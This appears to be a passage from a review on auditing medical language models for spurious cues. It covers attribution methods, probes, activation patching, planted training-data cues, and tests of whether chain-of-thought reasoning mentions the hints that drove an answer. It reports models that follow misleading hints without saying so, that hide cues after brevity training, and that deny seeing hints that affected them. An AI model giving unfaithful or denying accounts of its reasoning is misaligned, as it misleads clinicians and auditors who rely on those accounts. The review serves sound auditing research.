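| Integrated gradients, blank made of "unknown" or "masked" symbols | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, blank made of padding symbols | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The simplest method did best on BERT but missed about half the planted words in the LSTM's two-word task. With BERT, changing the symbol used for the blank text reduced the score for integrated gradients from 0.99 to 0.28. A developer should therefore plant a cue in their own notes, train the same type of model on them, and choose a method that finds the cue. That method may still miss natural cues, which are usually weaker.

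These experiments also require someone to know which words to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used images to study cases where nobody knows the cue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. For example, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model that relied on the tag.

Attribution maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, even for a model that did not use it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.46 for the model that did not. None of the attribution methods worked well when the cue was a blurred background. A hospital's writing style resembles the blur more than the tag because it affects the whole note.

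Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who were not warned about spurious cues gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanations and 3 when they saw any of three types of explanation. The explanations lowered people's confidence but did not lead them to reject the model. Participants who saw one type, which ranks training examples by their influence, also gave the sound model a median of 3, so it may just have made people more doubtful in general. Among participants who were warned, only one type lowered the faulty model's rating to 2, and it requires the user to name the suspected cue in advance.

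*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. But a detectable difference between explanations helps an auditor only if they can use it to identify the spurious feature.

### Information inside the network

A network processes a text in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the patient's gender or the hospital, from the numbers in one layer. If it succeeds on new notes, that layer contains information about the property, but the model may not use this information for the diagnosis. For example, an LLM may use the patient's gender to choose the right pronoun but not to answer medical questions.

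Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing it inside the network and watching the output. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, did this with OLMo-7B, an open LLM. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, copied the numbers it produced at one layer, and inserted them while the model was processing another text. This is called *activation patching*. When the model invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were female without the patch. A strong enough patch in one middle layer made all of them male. Information about race was spread over more layers and was harder to change.

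The researchers then took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes more often after a "female" patch than after a "male" one, by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The difference between "Black" and "White" patches was 8.25 points, though it varied considerably across four versions of the question. Stating the gender or race in the prompt instead gave differences of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. These results confirmed the direction of both effects, but the smaller difference for race suggested that patching might exaggerate its effect.

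In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses a layer's numbers as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Existing feature labels can mislead in medicine. For example, a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs was active for heart-valve replacements.

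Only 4.3% of the discharge summaries mentioned race, but a single feature from the larger of two Gemma 2 models distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.72. The corresponding feature in the smaller model activated on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, imprisonment and gunshot wounds.

Ahsan and Wallace then increased this feature's activity and asked whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. This is good evidence that the models can connect race with violence, but the size of the effect is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly by how many "yes" answers it produced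 on a separate set of summaries.

More realistic tasks gave a different result. When the researchers wrote the patient's race into otherwise identical summaries, the larger model's odds of reporting a risk of uterine fibroids were about 1.7 times as high for Black patients, a difference of 0.51 in log-odds. Switching off all the race features they had identified reduced this difference by only 0.05. An auditor who relied on those features alone might have wrongly concluded that race hardly mattered. Race may be mixed up with medical concepts in such notes, so that no small group of features captures all of it.

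Researchers can trace a cue more precisely when they have planted it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) paired one actor's name with good film reviews and another's with bad ones in 0.3% of the training data for GPT-2, an early LLM. Inserting the name linked to bad reviews into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. They traced much of the effect to a route through a few attention components in the later layers. Copying the activity along this route into reviews with a neutral name reproduced a little over half of the drop. A rare phrase in hospital notes could be just as hard to notice and have a similar effect.

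### Following an answer through the layers

An LLM's last step converts the numbers in its final layer into a score for each possible next word. The *logit lens* applies that step to earlier layers, to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. For a yes-or-no question, the leaning at layer $\ell$ is

$$m_\ell=z_\ell[\text{Yes}]-z_\ell[\text{No}]$$

where $z_\ell$ is the score the lens gives to each word. A positive number favours "yes". Readings from early layers are often noisy.

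In their 2026 study of 16 diseases, Sakib and colleagues used the lens on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the leaning either grew stronger from an early layer to the last, stayed about the same, or switched sides. Correct and incorrect answers followed almost the same curves when the leaning grew or switched. The curves helped to tell them apart only when the leaning stayed about the same. In most of the errors with a growing leaning, the lens showed a leaning towards the correct answer, but the model gave a different one.

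Sakib and colleagues use these patterns to decide which answers to correct. A single curve is not enough to identify a cue, so the lens is more useful for that purpose when applied to two versions of a note that differ only in one detail, such as the patient's gender. The layer where the two curves separate suggests where to look inside the network.

### From a high score to an edit

Even imperfect word scores can save time by suggesting which edits to try. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small classifiers for film reviews, news and software reports. An LLM edited the words with high attribution scores, and other models checked that the new text was fluent and kept the original meaning. Counting only texts that passed these checks, the edits exposed 2.3 times as many failures as edits chosen by simpler rules.

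Such checks cannot replace a clinician's review, though. One of the paper's sample edits changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which alters the opinion.

| Tool | Access required | Use in an audit | Edit needed to confirm the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP or occlusion | The model's probabilities for altered texts | Suggests influential words in a note | Change the suspected words across many notes, including related words together |
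| Integrated gradients or attention | The network's internal calculations | Suggests words quickly, without thousands of runs | The same edit, because a high score may be a false alarm |
| Probe | Numbers from the hidden layers | Shows whether a layer contains information about gender or hospital | Swap the gender, or rewrite the note in another hospital's format |
| Patching or changing a feature | Permission to alter the hidden layers | Shows whether a property can affect the answer, and where | State the property in the note and measure the effect at its normal strength |
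| Logit lens | Numbers from every layer | Shows where the answers to two versions separate | Compare the change with that caused by a harmless paraphrase |

If editing the highest-scoring word doesn't change the model's output, the score may be wrong, or another word may be supplying the same cue, as "wine" might if "beer" is removed. An auditor should remove the whole group of related words before ruling out the cue.

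## Whether a model's written reasons reveal the cue it used

An LLM can also explain its answer in words, which an auditor can read without access to the model's probabilities or hidden layers. Clinicians may take the explanation as an account of how the model reached its answer. It is a *faithful explanation* only if it names what determined the answer. A *plausible* explanation only has to convince the reader, and every medical statement in it can be true even if something it doesn't mention produced the answer.

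Many recent LLMs are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before a shorter response for the user. The leading companies withhold the full chain of thought, so a finding about it may be of little use to a hospital that sees only the response.

### One exam question, two tests

In one exam question, a 15-year-old who takes sertraline and haloperidol becomes rigid and feverish after surgery and breathes out far too much carbon dioxide. These signs suggest malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to some anaesthetics, and the right answer is dantrolene. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, added a misleading sentence to the question: "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as D. Cyproheptadine."

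The first test of faithfulness checks whether the chain of thought mentions such a cue:

1. Ask the question several times without the added sentence.
2. Add the sentence and ask again. If the model now chooses cyproheptadine much more often, the sentence affected its answer.
3. Read the chains of thought that end in cyproheptadine and check whether they give the sentence as a reason.

The usual score counts only the answers that the cue changed. If the cue changed 40 out of 100 answers and the reasoning mentioned it in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%.

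Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, chose cyproheptadine, and its chain of thought gave the added sentence as the reason. A version the researchers had trained to reason briefly made the same choice, but its chain of thought contained only a clinical argument. Such an argument is easy to write because cyproheptadine treats serotonin syndrome, which can result from sertraline and also causes fever and rigidity.

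The second test alters the model's reasoning. A tester could leave the misleading sentence in place, replace the chain of thought with three dots and ask for the answer. The written reasoning was unnecessary if the model still chooses cyproheptadine, but contributed if the model goes back to dantrolene. The tester could also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. Another version removes the misleading sentence from the question but keeps the reasoning the model wrote when the sentence was there. If the model then chooses cyproheptadine, the sentence influenced the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

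An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. In the brief version's case, the clinical argument may well have led to the final answer, while the misleading sentence determined which argument the model wrote.

### How often the reasoning mentions the cue

The first test comes from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased their prompts, for example by including worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. This changed the models' answers to difficult reasoning questions, but the models' explanations did not mention the bias.

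Reasoning models mention the cue somewhat more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a black square beside the right answers in some easy examples, then beside one option of the final question. When the square changed the answer, the best model without reasoning training mentioned it 3% of the time, while three reasoning models mentioned it 17%, 25% and 35% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six other kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

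Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models with similar hints and found much higher rates of acknowledgment. Text hints changed 10,276 answers to general-knowledge and science questions, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, according to a judge model's classifications. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. It also varied by type of hint, from 79% for hints supposedly from a stolen answer key to 54% for those attributed to a Stanford professor and 36% for reminders of an answer the model had supposedly given before.

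DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this study, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and the judge's broader definition may explain the difference. A second scoring method, which relied partly on keywords, raised the overall rate from 70% to 83% and one model's rate from 68% to 99%. Readers therefore need to know the hint's wording and the rule for counting a mention to interpret such a rate.

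A rough keyword count found the hint mentioned in the chain of thought in about 88% of cases, but in the visible response in only 29%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this gap systematic suppression, but a short response may omit the hint simply because it omits most of the reasoning.

### The same test on medical questions

Medical questions produce a similar spread. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) added seven kinds of misleading hint to 1,804 questions and scored whether models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning. GPT-4o scored about 20% to 30%, while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored up to 84%. Two kinds of hint averaged below 10%. One of them, a reminder of the model's earlier response, rarely changed the answer, so its low score either rests on few cases or, if the researchers divided by all answers as their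 formula states, is low simply because the hint rarely had an effect.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 MedQA questions, adding a line that named a wrong option as correct. Claude 4.1 Opus chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT-5 74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half the cases, while the other models' almost never did. Such a hint resembles an instruction, so it probably has more influence than a stray detail in a note. When they instead used three worked examples whose right answer was always B, much as Turpin and colleagues had done, the pattern had almost no effect.

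Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One version added a fabricated clinical claim in favour of a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. They then checked 1,153 of the questions for mentions of the added sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after a false claim | Response mentioned the claim | Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | Response mentioned the assertion |
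|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 90% | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 46% | 62% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 48% | 49% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often, but the responses mentioned it less. The chains of thought, which were available for two models, mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases.

These percentages include answers that the sentence did not change, so they are not comparable with Young's. A response may mention a false claim in order to reject it. Models chose the wrong option in 2% to 15% of responses that did not mention the false claim, but in 61% to 88% of those that did not mention the bare assertion. An auditor who sees no mention of a cue therefore cannot tell whether the model ignored it or followed it without comment.

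Training a model to reason more briefly can also hide a cue. Lewis-Lim et al. added misleading sentences about colleagues' opinions or common diagnoses to 150 MedQA questions. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that matched the cue, a monitoring model classified the reasoning as ignoring the cue in 6% of cases before the training and 40% after the heaviest shortening. In a smaller Qwen model, the share of cases in which the reasoning presented the cue as agreeing with a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. One chain of thought included the claim that colleagues "correctly identify" the wrong answer. Milder shortening usually had a much smaller effect, but a hospital that switches to a cheaper version of a model should still repeat the test.

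### When the right option disappears

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" instead of adding a cue. A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct for 68 of the questions. Six models were told to reason step by step and answered both versions.

| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Fall in percentage points |
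|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

If a model worked out the treatment from the case and then looked for it in the list, the replacement should have lowered its score only slightly. The large falls suggest that most of these models relied partly on recognising the right option. Clinical notes don't come with such a list, so the original exam scores probably overstate how well these models would do without one.

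Bedi and colleagues interpret the falls in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, but other causes are possible. Exam questions usually ask for the best option, so a model might correctly decide that the patient needs reassurance, fail to find that option and choose the nearest alternative. Rejecting every other option may also be harder than recognising one good one. The researchers did not test doctors on the altered questions, so it is unclear how much harder the questions became for anyone. They also report only accuracy, which does not show whether the written reasoning was wrong or the model's final choice did not match it.

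The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. This is consistent with their longer reasoning contributing to their answers, but they also differ from the other models in many other ways. DeepSeek-R1 answered only six fewer questions correctly, a drop that would be significant under the exact McNemar test only if no answer had changed from wrong to right.

### A partial record or a justification

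Some researchers regard written reasoning as a useful but incomplete record. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a few sentences cannot describe everything a network does, so an explanation that leaves out a hint is not necessarily false. They tested three small models on general questions that take several steps to answer. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it. When the researchers replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Some answers therefore depended on the written reasoning, but even at the highest rate, four in ten did not.

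They also generated many explanations for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one explanation in 16 mentioned a professor's opinion was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that a single explanation is merely incomplete. But if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would be

$$1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$$

and a clinician normally reads one explanation. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, generating more explanations hardly helped.

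A model's written reasons are most likely to be a useful record of how it reached an answer when it cannot easily get there without writing down intermediate results, as in a long dose calculation. It can follow a colleague's opinion without writing down any steps, so this kind of cue can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Other researchers regard the reasoning as a justification composed alongside the answer. They would expect the answer to stay the same when the reasoning is removed or corrupted, and the model to produce equally good arguments for whichever option a cue favours. In a related test, Afolabi and colleagues had models quote a phrase from the question for each step of reasoning, then blanked out the phrases one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

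This is weak evidence for the second view, because exam cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and one can make up for another. Afolabi and colleagues also found that deletions changed wrong answers to right ones at a higher rate than right answers to wrong ones. But ChatGPT-5, for example, started with only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, and every model's overall accuracy fell slightly.

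Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which the smallest of their three models had followed a cue without mentioning it. They removed the cue from each question, added the beginning of the chain, and had the model finish it. When the cue was a false clinical claim, the first 35% of a typical chain made the wrong answer as likely as not. When the cue was a bare assertion, it took 72%. The false claim seems to have distorted the reasoning itself, which supports the first view. With the bare assertion, much of the reasoning would not have led to the wrong answer without the cue, which is closer to the second view. The researchers did not run the same test on chains written without a cue, so the 72% may only reflect how late in a chain this model normally reaches an answer.

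An explanation may also be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do with the next patient. Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), measure this by asking a second model to predict the first model's answer to a related case, with and without the explanation. If $a_1$ is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and $a_0$ the share without it, the score is

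$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

A rise from 80% to 86% would score 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Explanations helped for every model tested. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that an LLM making the predictions can bypass the explanation, so a low score may partly reflect the predictor.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues got scores of 30% to 38% with three models before any shortening, mostly on predictions from descriptions of patients or customers. But the explanations made the predictions 2 to 3 percentage points worse in the cases where the model's answer changed, which are the cases that matter most to someone looking for spurious cues. In one chain of thought, the model dismissed a patient's genetic risk of diabetes and named glucose as the main factor. It then changed its answer for a patient who differed only in genetic risk.

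### What explanations do to clinicians

A rationale can make a wrong answer harder to catch because the reader checks the argument instead of the patient's record. For example, an argument for cyproheptadine could correctly state that sertraline can cause serotonin syndrome, which causes fever and rigidity. The doctor has to go back to the case to notice that the argument doesn't explain the patient's carbon dioxide level.

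Doctors can accept wrong advice even without a rationale. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The review calls it plausible that fluent language makes this worse, but reports finding no direct test. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

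*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which had a more favourable result. The study randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

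Part of this gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave the diagnosis alone. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but it was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong. That restriction, however, excludes cases where the format could have mattered most.

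In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw the diagnosis alone. The reasoning does not seem to have made wrong advice more persuasive or easier to reject, although Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it helped radiologists spot errors. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications matched a wrong first choice more often, 63% to 80% of the time. These comparisons involve only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the formats were not always wrong on the same cases.

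Patients may be less able than physicians to judge an explanation. Afolabi and colleagues showed five physicians and ten laypeople three models' answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well.

### What an auditor can infer

If a chain of thought cites alcohol in a note as a reason for reporting drug use, the auditor has a good lead and can check it by editing that part of the note. A cue that the reasoning presents as merely agreeing with its conclusion, such as a colleague's opinion, is worth checking the same way. If the reasoning mentions no cue, the auditor still has to test the likely ones.

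A model asked directly whether a cue influenced its answer may reply incorrectly. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hint in a question even though the hint had affected their answers.

Automatic monitoring can help when the chain of thought is available. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a small LLM check for signs of outside influence, at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of answers to questions without a cue. When it read GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought, it flagged 46% of the answers that matched a false cue, or 78% if its prompt described what to look for. It never flagged more than 32% when it read the visible responses instead. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data. A single misleading sentence may also be easier to detect than a hospital's writing style.

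A clinician can still check a model's rationale against the patient's record, for example by looking for the symptoms it cites and for findings it leaves out. If the reasoning is sound, it supports the answer for that patient, regardless of how the model reached it. But it does not show that the model will use the same evidence for the next patient.

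## Choosing a repair and checking that it works

Once an audit shows that a model relies on a spurious cue, how to repair it depends mainly on whether the developers know what the cue is and can retrain the model. A hospital that rents an LLM can usually change only the instructions and text it sends to the model.

| What the developers know and control | Repairs to try |
|---|---|
| They can retrain, and can mark the cue throughout the training data | Remove the cue, balance the data, add edited copies, or train for the worst-served group |
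| They can retrain, but can mark the cue only in a small sample | Retrain the last layer |
| They can retrain, but do not know the cue | Search for cues automatically, or restrict the model to known symptoms |
| They cannot retrain, but can read and change the model's internal scores | Steer individual answers |
| They can only send text | Change the prompt, or rewrite the text first |

### Changing the training data

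The simplest repair is to delete the cue from every text, in training and in use. This suits a cue that sits in one place, such as a letterhead, but works badly when other words carry the same information. Adam and colleagues deleted the explicit terms for race, and their models could still distinguish Black from White patients.

Balancing leaves the cue in the text but breaks its link with the label. In the invented clinic described earlier, 400 notes mention both alcohol and drug use, 400 mention neither, and 100 fall into each of the two mixed groups. Keeping 100 notes from each group makes alcohol useless as a predictor of drug use, but it discards 600 of the 1,000 notes. Developers can instead keep every note and add an edited copy, removing the mention of alcohol if there is one and inserting one if there isn't. That gives 2,000 notes, and half of those in each class mention alcohol.

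Style is harder to edit than a single word. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) describes rewriting each clinical note in the styles of other caregivers, so that a caregiver's writing habits are no longer correlated with particular outcomes. Rewriting can lose medical facts, so the prompt for rewriting hospital notes in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) lists terms that must stay unchanged, and one check is whether the clinical terms that define the label are present.

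Generated text can also introduce a new cue. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) worked with 1,635 posts that clinicians had annotated for suicide risk, and generated extra posts for the rarest categories. Of the generated posts, 16.8% shared an opening that never occurred in the real ones. A model could learn that opening as a sign of a rare category. None of their attempts to add generated posts or automatic labels measurably improved the results.

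### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group of texts at little cost. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Each group is a combination of cue and label, such as "mentions alcohol, no drug use".

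Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to do this. The program gives each group a weight $q_g$ and keeps adjusting the weights during training:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

$L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the clinic's four groups each start with a weight of 0.25, and the model has a loss of 0.1 on each of the two large groups and 1.2 on each of the two mixed ones. With $\eta=1$, set high to make the change visible, the weights become 0.125 for each large group and 0.375 for each mixed group. The model's next update then depends mostly on the notes where the alcohol rule fails.

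The researchers tested group DRO on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to appear in pairs labelled as contradictions. They split the pairs into six groups, by which of the three labels a pair had and whether it contained such a word. At first, BERT's accuracy on its worst group was 66%, the same as with ordinary training. A large network can memorise nearly all its training examples, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves group DRO no worst group to improve. When the researchers stopped training early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

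Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight is simpler than group DRO and worked nearly as well on two image tasks. On MNLI, however, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training. A developer should therefore try both methods and check the results on data the model has not seen.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO requires a cue label for every training text. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed retraining only a classifier's last layer, which requires fewer cue labels. The earlier layers turn a text $x$ into a list of features $z(x)$, and the last layer adds these up with weights $w$. If the relevant features are present but have too little weight, changing $w$ may be enough.

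The evidence that the features are present came from bird pictures. In one training set, water birds always appeared against water and land birds against land. A network trained on these pictures correctly classified only 38% of its worst group in ordinary test pictures, but 94% when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, even though it mostly relied on the background.

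The method has two stages. The developer trains the whole network as usual, then discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small set $B$ in which every group is the same size:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot z(x)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

The first term is the log-loss. The second, whose strength is $\lambda$, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The table gives Kirichenko and colleagues' results with BERT on MNLI and on classifying online comments as toxic or not. For the comments, each group combined a label with a mention of one of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim".

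| Method | Cue labels needed for training | Sentence pairs, worst group | Sentence pairs, average | Comments, worst group | Comments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO | All training texts | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | A smaller validation set | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining only the last layer cannot recover any relevant information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out this problem in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, and they got better worst-group accuracy by retraining on features from all the layers. This could matter for clinical notes, where the relevant evidence may be a rare abbreviation that training did little to preserve.

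When the cues are unlabelled, UNMASK's rules can define the groups. With two labels, a rule such as "the note mentions alcohol" sorts the texts into four groups, according to their label and whether they match the rule. Ravuru and Srivastava cut these groups to equal size, pooled them across all the rules the model had been shown to use, and retrained the last layer. On the toxic comments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. These results are about as good as those Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-labelled identities.

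The same recipe failed on MNLI. It lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust, although Kirichenko and colleagues had improved BERT on the same collection. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer cannot correct patterns spread over three labels. Their groups also came from nine rules, most of which did not concern negation. No repair they tried was best on both tasks, and they tested none on health text. A good result on another collection is therefore only a reason to try a method.

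### Restricting the model to symptoms

A developer who cannot list the spurious cues can instead specify what the model may use. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at this with the PHQ-9 questionnaire in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*. They trained nine small classifiers, one for each symptom in the questionnaire, such as poor sleep or loss of interest. A separate depression model then received only the nine symptom scores for each post, not its words.

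The researchers took training examples for the symptom classifiers from phrases such as "can't sleep", mostly in mental-health forums. They added negative examples in which "I" became "she" or "tired" became "never tired", so that the classifiers would learn to distinguish having a symptom from merely mentioning one. They froze the classifiers before training the depression model so that this training could not shift them towards other cues.

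The table shows the AUC of models trained to separate members of a depression forum from users of r/AskReddit, a general question forum. The other two collections, eRisk and RSDD, also come from Reddit, but their depressed users had stated a diagnosis.

| Input to the depression model | Same collection | eRisk | RSDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine symptom scores | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Nine symptom scores and one unrestricted score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
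| Full text representation from BERT | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Of the three models, the restricted one did worst on the collection it was trained on and best on the other two. The model in the middle row could also learn one extra score from the text for any purpose, and this alone lowered the AUC on RSDD from 0.78 to 0.59. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts, which is plausible because the extra score helped only on the collection used for training.

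The benefit depended on the training collection. Models trained on RSDD transferred no better with symptom scores than without them (on eRisk, the AUC was 0.80 with the scores and 0.84 without; on the forum data, it was 0.82 for both). RSDD has matched controls and leaves out posts from mental-health forums, so it may have contained fewer easy cues.

All three collections use proxy labels from one platform, so this is evidence of better transfer between Reddit datasets but provides little evidence about patients. Some of the symptom classifiers were also weak, with F1 scores against human labels ranging from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems. Typical errors included misclassifying the sentence "I completely lost my interest in him".

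Shelat and colleagues used clinical knowledge in another way, to help a model identify which of 24 factors, such as hopelessness or a recent loss, a post showed. When they gave the model the written definition of each factor and asked whether the post matched it, macro-F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.62, with the same underlying model and training data. The same approach failed at marking the words that justified a risk level, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.78 for an ordinary word-by-word classifier. The annotators' manual defined the factors but didn't specify which words count as justification.

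Only 5 of the 31 techniques tested gave a reliable improvement. One of the five limited handwritten rules to the passage that other models had marked as evidence. For a rule about completed acts, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 28% to 67% in posts containing its trigger phrase, because the rule no longer reacted to the phrase outside that passage. But these scores measure accuracy on similar posts, and a model can become more accurate without relying less on spurious cues.

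The researchers in the study added a layer of named clinical concepts to a risk classifier, which scored 0.736. It scored 0.740 when they set every concept to zero, because it also had a direct connection to the full text representation and could classify without the concepts. A symptom-based model can fail in the same way, displaying a list of recognised symptoms that makes it look clinically grounded even though its answer doesn't depend on them.

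### Prompts and rewriting

Singh and colleagues compared several repairs for models that a hospital cannot retrain. They used the 1,000 retold exam cases, which models answered less accurately when a patient told the story than when a clinician did. The averages below cover 11 models.

| Method | Clinician's voice | Patients' voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
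| Instruction to ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Chain of thought | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Chain of thought and the instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fill in a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |

The instruction narrowed the gap by 14%, but only by making the models worse at the clinician's versions, so patients gained nothing. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better.

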